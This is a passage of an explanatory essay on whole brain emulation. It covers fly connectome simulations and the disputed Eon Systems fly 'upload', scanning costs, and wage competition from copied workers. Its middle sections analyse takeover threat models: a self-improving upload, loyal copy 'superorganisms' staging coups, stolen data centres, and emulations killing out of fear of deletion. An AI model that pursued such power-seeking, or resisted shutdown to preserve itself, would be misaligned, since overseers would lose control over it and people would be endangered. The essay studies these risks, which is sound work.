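Philip Shiu, one of the authors of the 2025 report, had already led a project to run the fly connectome as a program. The model uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which are about as simple as spiking neurons get. Each one follows a single equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage, I is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the cell's electrical resistance and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets.

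Shiu and colleagues used this equation to model about 127,400 neurons. They calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the entire brain, and made it positive or negative according to the predicted neurotransmitter. They fitted only that constant, choosing it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would make a neuron that extends the proboscis fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then compared the model with experiments on real flies, for example by silencing the same neurons in both, and 91% of 164 predictions were correct.

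This is the best evidence so far that wiring carries much of the information. But the tests mostly concerned the feeding and grooming circuits, which biologists already knew well. The simulated neurons are also inactive until someone stimulates them, whereas a real fly's neurons are active all the time. The simulation omits gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond.

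### Why a wiring diagram does not settle behaviour

A diagram of which neurons connect looks the same whether two neurons excite each other or inhibit each other. If they excite each other, activity in one will tend to switch on the other, and both may stay on. If they inhibit each other, the more active cell suppresses the other. Electron microscope images give only limited help in telling the two cases apart, and they show almost nothing of the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a cell responds.

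The wiring of the worm C. elegans has been public for forty years, yet the most integrated model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm, covers 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons. It reproduces zigzag crawling towards a chemical. In a 2023 experiment, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

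Worms of the same age can also differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections. Since worms evidently function with many different wirings, an emulation of a generic worm may not need to match any one of them exactly. There is less reason for optimism about copying an individual person, because nobody knows which differences between brains make people who they are.

More recordings of brain activity would help, but researchers also have to stimulate particular neurons and see how the others respond. Many different settings of a model can produce the same activity, so a model that closely matches the recordings may still have the wrong settings.

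### The fly "upload" of March 2026

In early March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems appeared to have moved well beyond this work. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation research, chief executive Michael Andregg seemed to confirm a couple of days later that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that the model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and was connected to a body in a physics simulator.

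Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. It described the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress" and acknowledged that the work built directly on the published connectome and other groups' brain models.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique published on Substack, asked for evidence that a video can't provide. A real fly tracks its heading with a ring of neurons, in which a bump of activity moves around as the fly turns. An emulated fly should have this bump too, and the critique asked whether Eon's did. It also asked how the brain controlled the legs, since the system seemed to lack a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

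Another reply was *The digital sphinx*, whose reviewer at the journal eLife took its main purpose to be dispelling Eon's claims. It connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly's body through an adjustable interface, then used reinforcement learning to train the interface to produce walking. If training can make a fly's body walk using the brain of a worm, which has no legs, then a walking fly is very weak evidence for the brain model that controls it. How far this undermines Eon's demonstration depends on how much of its fly's movement came from the link between brain and body.

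The Eon fly seems to be a step towards giving brain models bodies, but calling it an upload seems misleading. The roadmap suggests a much more demanding test, in which researchers train an animal before scanning it and then check whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned.

In June 2026, *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system, including how it connects with the rest of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the map shows many local circuits working together, which challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally. Sandberg and Bostrom had assumed that an emulation would need only the brain and some parts of the body. That may still be enough for an emulation that does only mental work, such as legal work, but it looks doubtful for one that has to control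 a walking body.

### What AI has changed

AI has helped most with tracing neurons. In 2018, reconstructing a fly neuron by hand took an average of 11.2 hours. In FlyWire, people instead corrected an automatic reconstruction in 19 minutes per neuron, a 35-fold speedup.

Mouse neurons are much harder to proofread. Checking just the local branches of one large cortical neuron from the MICrONS sample takes about 40 hours. In 2025, Januszewski and colleagues introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that generates many ways of joining neuron fragments and uses a second model to identify which results look like real neurons. It raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. If the same gain applied to the MICrONS neuron, checking its local branches would take about half an hour.

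Machine learning can also help estimate properties of neurons that a wiring map doesn't show. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, fixed the connections from anatomy, and trained the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion in film clips. Known motion-detecting cells in the model then behaved much as they do in real flies. This result depended strongly on having the right wiring and on correctly specifying whether each connection excites or inhibits, so it was not due to training alone.

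Other researchers ignore the wiring and train networks on recordings of neural activity. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings, then used it to predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex would respond to new films. This approach, which the roadmap calls simulation, needs a lot of data. Simeon and colleagues' results for the worm imply that extending predictions from about 20 time steps to 180, or roughly two minutes, would take recordings from 8,400 worms instead of the 284 they had.

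### What a mouse or a human would cost

*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reports that Eon wants to emulate a full mouse brain within two years, and calls this timeline ambitious "to put it generously". The figures in Zanichelli and colleagues' report support this judgment. The running costs in the table are the number of microscope-hours multiplied by their price of $1,000 to $5,000 per hour, and the human figures for proofreading and memory are the mouse figures scaled up in proportion to the number of neurons.

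| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | About 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
| Electron microscopes | 20 for four years | 30,000 for ten years |
| Running the microscopes | $0.7 to $3.5 billion | $2.6 to $13 trillion |
| Proofreading without the newest AI | $1 billion or more | $1.2 trillion or more |
| Memory to run a simple model | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1 to 3 petabytes |

The microscope estimate for the mouse assumes the machines run day and night at a good speed. Another passage of the same report suggests using 40 to 50 microscopes for five years. The human figures mainly show that the method would have to change, because nobody would pay today's hourly rate for 30,000 microscopes. The raw images of one human brain would fill about a seventh of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, although AI-based compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold.

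If an 84-fold gain in proofreading held across whole brains, it would cut that cost to about $12 million for a mouse and $14 billion for a human. Imaging would then be the main expense, and better software speeds up imaging much less than proofreading.

Expansion microscopy might offer a way to scan whole brains. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which makes its details large enough for ordinary light microscopes. In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues used it to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in six and a half hours. At that rate, a hundred microscopes would need between three and four years to image a whole mouse brain, though nobody has tried the method at anything like that scale. The equipment is relatively inexpensive, and the method can also show some of the proteins that electron microscopes miss, which helps with inferring behaviour from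 wiring.

Current projects are much smaller, and the largest aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. Changes in US government funding priorities seem to have affected one of these projects in 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### The obstacles that remain

Preserved brain tissue can be stored until microscopes improve, but neural activity has to be recorded in a living brain. Nobody has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at single-neuron resolution. In mice, the record is about a million neurons at two images per second, which is too slow to detect individual spikes. In humans, a probe inserted during surgery records about a hundred neurons. Light scatters in brain tissue, so optical methods can't image neurons far below the surface. Zanichelli and colleagues expect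 that recording a complete human brain at single-neuron resolution will never be possible.

Anyone emulating a human would therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and the molecules they contain. Researchers plan to learn the rules for doing this in small animals, where they can check the answers, and then apply them to people. One encouraging result comes from Holler and colleagues, who found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in the mouse somatosensory cortex. But a rule that works in mice might fail in humans in ways that would be very hard to detect.

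Learning is another obstacle, because a scan captures the brain at a single moment and researchers cannot yet reliably track how a living brain's synapses keep changing. An emulation without the right rules for these changes might keep its old memories but be unable to form new ones, which would make it a poor candidate for Bostrom's self-improving upload.

80,000 Hours argues that emulations of simple organisms will very probably come before human ones, which would give society some warning. That order seems right, but the interval could be short. Zanichelli and colleagues expect success with a mouse to trigger massive investment in human emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that extra money can readily buy more scanning and computing, but is less effective at closing gaps in neuroscience. If those gaps closed first, perhaps with the help of AI, going from mouse to human would mostly require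 building more microscopes and computers.

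## How emulations could seize power or kill

If neuroscientists overcome these obstacles and somebody runs a faithful emulation of a human being, the emulation would at first have the abilities of one person and depend completely on people who could switch it off. To threaten anyone, it would need an advantage that people lack. It might get far ahead of everyone else by thinking faster, or form an unusually loyal organisation with its own copies. A dispute over who owns emulations could also grow into a war.

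### One emulation far ahead of everyone else

In Bostrom's 2002 takeover scenario, a single upload keeps improving its own mind until nobody can stop it. He mentions three ways to make an upload more intelligent: run it faster, give it more computing resources or streamline its architecture. The first two mostly take money. The third requires knowing which changes to the mind would help.

The first upload probably wouldn't know how to improve itself, because it would understand its own synapses no better than the original person did. But it could experiment by altering its software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, as Shulman (2010) suggests in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He expects most such alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the upload would try them on many copies, keep the rare improvement and delete the rest.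 It would need copies that accept deletion, or would have to delete them against their will.

Copying and speed don't require any such insight. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an opinion piece about Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, points out that together they could turn one uploaded brain into a vast population of very fast thinkers. Suppose 10,000 copies run at 1,000 times human speed. In one calendar day, each copy lives through 1,000 days, so the group gets

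10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million person-days, or about 27,000 person-years.

If the copies kept ordinary working hours, they would do as much work in a day as 27,000 employees do in a year. They could finish the 33 person-years of proofreading that the fly connectome required in under two minutes, if the work could be divided perfectly among them.

| Copies | Speed relative to a human | Person-years per calendar day | Time each copy experiences in that day |
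|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 1 | 27 | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 27,000 | 2.7 years |
| 10 million | 1 | 27,000 | 1 day |

The last two rows have the same total. Ten million people with one day each and ten thousand people with 2.7 years each can both check a lot of documents, but only the smaller group can learn a new field.

### What the figure leaves out

The biggest omission is hardware. Ten thousand models like the Digital Twin Brain, a human-scale simulation, would need 140 million graphics processors, and they would run so slowly that together they would do the work of only 84 to 154 people. Better engineering would improve on this, but a faithful emulation would also need more detailed neurons and many more synapses.

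Running emulations faster may be harder than running more of them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the connections between processors, rather than processing power. Adding processors doesn't make signals travel between them faster. If a model updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond, then at 1,000 times human speed the computer has 100 nanoseconds for each update. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so a message couldn't cross a machine the size of a large building before the next update was due. Running at that speed would therefore take much more compact hardware or a model that needs to communicate less often. Extra copies don't have this problem because each can run on its own machine.

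The figure also applies only to thinking. To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a week spent growing a cell culture would feel like 19 years, and a three-month wait for chips would feel like 250 years. An hour's wait for a human to answer an email would feel like six weeks. The emulation's advantage would be greatest in programming, mathematics and planning, and much smaller in work that involves building or testing things. Bostrom suggests that the upload might, for example, use its intelligence to perfect designs for nanotechnology, but somebody would still have to build and test the devices.

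Each additional copy also adds less. Ten thousand copies of one chemist know the same chemistry and are likely to overlook the same things, and some research steps have to be done in sequence no matter how many people are available.

Even if these problems wasted 99% of the effort, the group would still do 274 person-years of work a day, or about 100,000 a year. That would make it a formidable organisation, but several companies employ more people and none has taken over the world. To take over, the copies would have to work together much better than a company's staff or be much more intelligent, and everyone else would have to lack emulations of their own.

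Whether others also have emulations depends partly on timing. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that it would broadly be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation will be slow and expensive, and others can catch up. If the last requirement is a discovery in neuroscience, fast computers will already exist, and whoever makes the discovery can run thousands of fast copies within days. Computing has advanced far more than neuroscience since 2014, so the safer order, with computing power last, now looks less likely.

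They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. The benefit presumably comes from variety, since if scans of many people are in storage when someone learns how to run them, the first emulations don't all have to be copies of one person.

### Copies that are loyal to one another

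A coup normally takes many people, which is its main weakness. Soldiers may refuse to fire, officials may stall, and any conspirator may go to the police. If a plot needs 500 people and each has an independent 1% chance of giving it away, the chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the 500 are instead identical copies of one emulation in identical situations, they will tend to make the same choice, so the chance that nobody betrays the plot is closer to 99%.

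Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described how such groups could form. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Superorganisms could appear without anyone planning a coup, because they would also be useful to businesses.

A company might save the state of an emulated lawyer on a morning when she is rested and alert. For each short task, the company would start a fresh copy from that saved state and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. A lawyer who cared about her own survival would try to escape, while one who didn't mind deletion would keep working. Shulman argues that under intense competition, even a modest advantage would let lineages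 that accept deletion crowd out the others.

Shulman gives some reasons to think that emulations might accept being deleted and replaced by a saved copy. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of the philosophers asked accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman admits that the survey didn't ask about copies that exist side by side. Someone who shares Parfit's view of survival might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway. A soldier prepared to die for her country might be prepared to do so a hundred million times if other copies will take up her commitments.

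The same methods can produce trusted soldiers. Every copy from a saved state begins with the same loyalties, so examiners can put some copies through psychological tests and staged temptations, inspect their software, and apply the results to the rest. Experience might later change a copy's loyalties, but a copy that consents to deletion after a short shift is deleted before that can happen. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of such copies. Shulman imagines one for every other resident, which would allow surveillance on a scale no dictatorship has managed.

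That could bring about a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. Shulman does not think this would have to be bad. Incorruptible police could also enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Two states that distrust each other could send joint inspection teams, with copies from both sides watching one another, and regularly reset the inspectors so that they couldn't carry secrets home. Superorganisms would make permanent totalitarian rule easier while reducing the risks of uncontrolled competition.

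A much less reassuring example from Shulman is a nuclear standoff in which a first strike would completely destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. This would be a disaster for ordinary people, who would each face a 90% chance of death. But a superorganism could run new copies as soon as it had new hardware, and Shulman says the loss would be no worse than the usual deletions. Recovering from 10% takes fewer than four doublings. Any biological humans in the attacking country would die too, and nobody could restore them from a backup.

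### Would the loyalty last?

Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that organisms and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty on small scales, such as a team, but much less on larger ones, such as a nation. Copies that do different jobs have to adapt to them, and nobody may know how to merge what they learn into a single mind. If every copy starts from the same saved state and lives for an hour, the group will be slow to innovate. Hanson also thought that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains Shulman described. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to a life that ends when it can no longer pay for itself, and it would not need to be devoted to anybody.

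This is a strong argument against the idea that superorganisms would dominate the economy, but a weaker one against the possibility of a coup. A coup may need loyalty for only a few weeks, and its soldiers don't need new ideas. Hanson accepted that workers copied from one intensely trained emulation would coordinate somewhat better, which may be enough for a coup if one of those workers is a police officer.

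A better objection is that copies share the original's values, including selfishness. A commenter on Hanson's post noted that emulations who all put the individual first would gain little as a superorganism. This is a problem for Bostrom's scenario, in which an egoist upload takes over. If the egoist made ten thousand copies, each would want to run the world and would know what the others were thinking. The egoist could avoid this by running a single mind very fast, by using copies of someone more obedient, or by caring about all copies as if they were one person. The first option gives up the advantage of numbers, and the other two depend on loyalty.

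Identical copies also share weaknesses. If the original would refuse to fire on a crowd, a whole army of copies will probably refuse, and a trick that fools one police officer may fool every other copy.

### Stolen and altered minds

Emulations could also be victims. A thief who copies a file containing a person has kidnapped someone, and the owner may not notice because the original file is still there. The thief could force the copy to work, interrogate it repeatedly from the same starting point, or edit it until it obeys. The victim might have no legal protection. Gizmodo warned that, without proper foresight, society might treat a successful human emulation as a non-entity.

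Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger of emulation depends strongly on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulations need processor time as people need food. If emulations can enforce property rights in processor time, they consider the technology comparatively safe. If processor time is ultimately easy to steal, they think the arrival of emulation is more likely to destabilise world politics.

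One of their scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins". A post in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on the forum of the science fiction project Orion's Arm, calls it "intriguing and disturbing". Taken literally, the title means that anyone who attacks a computer gets in. A group could then break into a data centre, delete or enslave the minds there, and fill it with copies of its own members, who would attack the next one. If the group starts with 1% of the world's computing power and doubles its share with each round of theft, it has everything after seven rounds. Since nobody can defend against this, the only protection is to attack first or disconnect. The threat of retaliation doesn't help much, because the victims have been deleted or now work for the attacker.

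Real computer security is not that hopeless, and a guarded, offline data centre is hard to steal from. But an emulation can't earn much money offline, so most would probably accept some risk.

The same forum post points out that if other kinds of AI arrive before emulation, a highly competent one could probably hack or enslave an emulation relatively easily. That order now looks likely, which makes it harder to see emulations as the ones seizing power, and they might be among the first victims instead.

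Eckersley and Sandberg argue that publishing the methods would make emulation safer if the computers running emulations can be secure, but that openness may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They point to arguments that secure computers may be possible, and so tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

The reasoning is plausible. If computers are secure, openness stops any one group from gaining the large lead that the takeover scenario requires. If they are insecure, openness lets anyone who steals an emulated mind run it. But secrecy would also be difficult in an insecure world, since the best attackers could steal the code, so openness may make less difference there. Still, a laboratory can publish its code later but can't take it back once published, so it would be sensible to settle the security question before releasing the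 last piece needed to emulate a human.

### How a war could start

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) expect armies to be attracted to emulations, which would offer human intelligence without needing sleep. They think digital soldiers would make wars bloodier, more secretive and worse for civilians, rather than replacing human casualties with broken machines. These wars would begin between human states, with emulations on both sides.

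A war between humans and emulations could begin because each side fears the other, even if neither hates the other. Early on, humans would control the power stations and the data centers that emulations run in. They may worry that emulations will soon be too strong to control, which would give them a reason to switch the emulations off while they still can. The emulations would know this, so they would have a reason to act first.

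Differences in speed make the problem worse. If a human government takes one day to consider an offer, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed wait 2.7 years for the answer. They have time to suspect a trick, prepare for conflict and replace the leaders who made the offer. The human negotiators would be dealing with people whose politics had changed within a day.

Humans and emulations would also be vulnerable to different weapons. An engineered virus could kill humans without infecting emulations. Humans could cut off the electricity, which would stop emulations at once but leave most people alive for a while. Scientific American notes that if emulations live in a few giant cities, as Hanson's book proposes, a few large bombs could destroy them all. Unlike in an ordinary nuclear standoff, where both sides fear the same weapon, each side might have a weapon it could use without much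 direct harm to itself.

### Why would a copied person kill?

The usual argument for optimism is that emulations would be like humans in the ways that matter. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises reasons Bostrom gave in 2014: we have long experience of reasoning about people, emulations should be able to reason about us, and they should have similar motives and values. The paper adds that we may not be able to reason about emulations that run much faster than we do. 80,000 Hours also doubts that human motives would stay the same in an alien digital environment, and points out that humans can be selfish and cruel anyway.

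Fear of deletion is the most understandable motive. An emulation knows that someone can end its life with a command, perhaps to free up memory, and most people think killing in self-defence is sometimes justified. But the emulation mainly needs a safe computer or a law against deleting it, and there are far more direct ways to get either than killing eight billion people. Backups would also make deletion less frightening to emulations that think a backup preserves what matters.

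Abuse gives a stronger motive, because it adds anger to fear. A cruel owner could run an emulation so fast that it suffers years of misery in an afternoon, then make a thousand copies of it. Still, enslaved people have mostly wanted freedom rather than the death of every free person, and many free people would side with the emulations. The greater danger may be a single abused emulation that escapes and can copy itself, because it could create a whole population that shares its desire for revenge.

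Attempts to prevent emulations from revolting could provoke a revolt. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that AI development should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. With emulations, these aims readily conflict. Confinement, constant surveillance, editing and a kill switch are sensible precautions against a dangerous program, but using them on a biological person would be a crime.

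Emulations and humans could become rivals even without a grievance, by competing for electricity, land or political power. People have killed each other over all of these. Trade and property law usually make sharing a better option than fighting. A new emulation would also have human friends and relatives, but those ties might not last. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 1,000 years for every year of its daughter's life, and copies made later might know her only from old memories.

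Damage from a poor scan is more likely to produce a confused or disabled person than a murderer. A damaged emulation would be dangerous only if it lost empathy or self-control but kept the ability to plan. That is possible, since some highly capable people have little empathy, but random damage would rarely be so selective. Testers could compare the emulation's behavior with what friends and colleagues knew of the original person, and most serious faults would show up quickly. But testers could miss a subtle fault that appears only under stress, and every copy would then have it.

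### Choosing the first person

A faithful emulation's character depends on the person scanned, so Shulman recommended carefully selecting, testing and cultivating early emulations. Feygin and colleagues tried to work out whom to scan. They compare the choice to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have" and would not leave it to a popular election.

Feygin and colleagues' ideal candidate is a volunteer aged 21 to 65, a competent researcher who avoids conflict, gets on with others and has long been satisfied with life. This person should care more about everyone's welfare than about power or tradition. Feygin and colleagues would exclude the project's staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. They would also add a training period like the one NASA gave astronauts, partly so that people with doubts could withdraw in time.

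Much of this is sensible, but recruitment would be a problem. The only realistic kind of scan destroys the brain, and contented people in their mental prime have the most to lose from that. The most likely volunteers would be the dying, the desperate, and people with very firm views about personal identity. An aversion to conflict would make an emulation less likely to start a revolt, but perhaps more likely to go along with an owner who wants a loyal police force. If an army created emulations first, it would choose people by different criteria.

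No test can show how somebody will behave after centuries of life or with unprecedented power. Feygin and colleagues think it highly probable that an immortal emulation would eventually turn malicious. They offer little argument for this, but a simple calculation shows why it might be a concern. If an emulation has a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in each year it experiences, the chance that it does so within 1,000 years is 63%. At 1,000 times human speed, it would experience those years in one calendar year. The calculation assumes that the risk never falls, though people often become less violent with age. Shulman's method of regularly returning emulations to a saved state would avoid the problem because none would accumulate centuries of experience.

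### Power without extermination

To seize power, emulations would need to control computers, money, weapons and the main institutions. To kill everyone, they would also have to reach people in remote villages, bunkers and submarines, who pose little threat to a government that already controls everything else. A faithful copy of an ambitious person is much more likely to try to seize power than to kill everyone, because many people in history have wanted to rule but very few have wanted everyone dead.

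Until robots can run the power grid and the chip factories, emulations that killed everyone would also be killing themselves, because they would depend on humans for electricity, cooling and replacement parts. Ten thousand fast emulated engineers might make automating that work their first project, and humanity would lose this protection if they succeeded.

After a takeover, humans could still die without anyone setting out to exterminate them. The rulers might lose control of a weapon, fight among themselves with no regard for bystanders, or put down a human rebellion with a virus that spreads further than they intended. They might also leave people without an income. The emulations in power might not stay faithful copies. Shulman warned that, before any singleton formed, competition could force emulations to adopt alterations that raised productivity but damaged their sanity or human values.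 The arguments for expecting human restraint apply to the original person and to early copies, but they get weaker with each alteration.

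## How competition could displace humans without violence

Emulations could displace humans without breaking any law, by doing the same work for less money. Hanson has worked out this possibility in the most detail, first in his 1994 essay and then in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. Like the essay, the book assumes that emulation arrives before AI that can replace most workers, perhaps within a century. Even if that assumption is wrong, most of the economic argument applies to any worker that a company can copy.

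### Why copying lowers wages

In the 1994 essay, someone offers to pay for a second copy of an emulated contract lawyer. The copy would start without savings and might owe money for its own hardware. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy could repay the loan and still have a life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so investors keep lending until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest income she would accept.

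Emulated workers can fill a market even if very few people are willing to be copied. If 99 of the first 100 emulated lawyers find the idea of copying themselves repulsive, the hundredth can still make enough copies to supply the whole market. Hanson expected a large fraction of all contract lawyers to be copies of one person.

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson breaks an emulation's wage into three costs:

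w = h + T/n + m

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, n is the number of copies that share the training, and m is the extra pay needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs $500,000, a human lawyer has to earn that back in a single career, but 100,000 copies sharing the training would each have to earn back only $5.

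That leaves hardware as the main cost, and employers can cut that too. If the hardware costs $2 an hour, an emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen costs $6 per hour of work. A copy that ends after its eight-hour shift costs $2 per hour of work. Hanson thinks this saving is large enough that most emulated workers would be short-lived copies.

Human workers would have some protection at first. People learn much of their job from colleagues, and this would take time even for an emulation that thinks fast. An emulation without a good robot body can't clean a building, so Hanson thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers.

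### The wage ceiling

Once emulations can do a job, employers have no reason to pay a human more than an emulation would cost:

human wage ≤ cost of an equivalent emulation

Both sides refer to the same amount and quality of work. The ceiling has no effect while emulations are expensive. If an emulated accountant costs $5,000 an hour, human accountants can ignore it.

Suppose instead that an equivalent emulation costs $50 an hour and that the cost halves every 18 months. After t years it is

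50 × (1/2)^(t/1.5) dollars an hour.

The ceiling is $12.50 an hour after three years and about $3 after six. It falls below $1 after about eight and a half years (1.5 × log₂ 50). Someone who needs $20 a day and can work ten hours would no longer earn enough after seven years, however good they were at the job.

If the first emulations cost $5,000 an hour instead of $50, and the cost halves every 18 months, humans gain only ten more years. If the cost halves every three years instead, the fall from $50 to $1 takes 17 years.

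Machines have mostly raised wages so far, which might seem to count against all this. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, shows how one model can produce both results. Output is

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machines intelligent enough to replace them, U. While such machines cost too much, U is zero, and better computers make human workers more productive, so wages rise. Once investors find it profitable to build them, a worker is worth only what it costs to make another one, and wages fall along with computer prices. Wages that have risen for two centuries are therefore weak evidence about what happens after that point.

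*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds a similar ceiling on wages when the competitor is synthetic AI, and that ceiling would limit the wages of emulations too. In its model, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to reproduce human work, which is what that computing power would be worth in its best other use. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work may never be automated because computing power will go to more important problems. If demand for computers grows faster than supply, their rent can stay high even as they get cheaper to make, and the ceiling falls more slowly than in the example above.

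Human wages might have no ceiling in jobs where an emulation doesn't count as equivalent. Rich people may want a human waiter because the waiter is human, and Hanson predicts that human servants could become status symbols. In his model, if owners of capital spend a constant share of their income on such services, human wages rise with the economy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes another exception, in which labour keeps a fixed share of income as long as some essential physical task cannot be automated. This exception seems less likely to help humans compete with emulations, which would already have human skill at controlling a body and would need only a good enough robot.

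### Living on capital

Low wages need not make humans poor if they own the computers. Hanson's model uses conservative assumptions, including that computer prices halve every two years. In the model, world output grows by 4.3% a year without intelligent machines and by 45% a year with them, doubling every 18 months. If 5% of income still goes to work that only humans do, output doubles every 27 months.

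If the ceiling already applies to a woman who earns $50,000 a year from her job and $5,000 from investments, then after ten years at these rates her wage would have halved five times, to about $1,600. If she had kept her share of the world's capital, her investment income would have grown 90-fold, to $450,000, though she would have to reinvest some of that income to keep her share.

Hanson's book predicts much faster growth, with the economy doubling every month as a working estimate. One argument is that factories can already produce their own value in machinery within a few months. Another is that farming and industry each sped up growth enormously, so the next era might too. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), calls these arguments "astoundingly weak" and points to bottlenecks such as zoning, natural resources and any crucial task that emulations do badly.

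Hanson answered that one could have said the same before farming or industry. In a reply on Econlib, Caplan argued that monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and put the chance of such growth at one in a million even if emulations exist. That seems far too confident, but Caplan is right that such growth takes more than fast workers. Slower growth would be worse for humans, because the wage ceiling falls with the price of emulations whether or not investments grow rapidly.

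Many people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson advised them to buy shares, or to find ways to sell part of their future wages, while those wages are still worth something. He told io9 that people without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans". He also suggested in 1994 that governments could tax uploads and compensate those who lose out. The tax need not be high. If output grew 90-fold, about 1.1% of it would equal everything the world produces today, so mass poverty would be a political failure.

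Caplan objects to calling these humans "marginalized". They would be outnumbered and do little of the work, but they would be fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge, like a company's shareholders. In reply to a reader of Caplan's post, Hanson asked how much control shareholders really have over public firms. Shareholders would probably have less control over a firm whose managers think 1,000 times faster than they do.

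### Would emulations respect human property?

Hanson's book calls it "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans could become the retirees of an emulation economy. Workers today don't kill pensioners and take their savings, partly because that would threaten legal and financial systems that the workers also rely on. If emulations used the same courts and banks as humans, robbing humans would endanger the emulations' own property.

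Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* compares preparing for a future with robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree wants neighbours who respect property, and the neighbours' other values matter much less. Hanson therefore thinks sharing good law with future robots matters more than giving them the right values.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why law might protect the weak even if the powerful don't care about them. Law amounts to a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to win over most of that group before somebody reports the plot. Once a majority has robbed one minority, it is easier to rob another, so many members of the majority have reason to worry that they will be next.

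In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi makes the same argument about synthetic AI and asks why the other American states don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he adds that the protection could extend to humans who do no useful work.

The argument is weakest when the victims are easy to tell apart from everyone else. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that a clear dividing line makes it easier to guess which side others will take, and lets the robbers treat the case as an exception. The line between flesh and software is very clear. European settlers in North America took land from indigenous peoples while relying on property law among themselves, and their own deeds kept their value. The post recommends blurring the line with a wide variety of robots and human-machine mixtures, and having a single legal system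 for all of them.

Hanson also hopes humans would find allies among retired emulations, who would run slowly to save money. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of an emulation that would pay $100 a year to run at full speed. With $10 saved at 1% interest, it could run indefinitely at a thousandth of that speed. Such retirees would be as easy to rob as humans and would want strong protection for idle savings. But working emulations could protect retirees and still rob humans, because they expect to retire themselves and, as Hanson admits, don't expect to become human.

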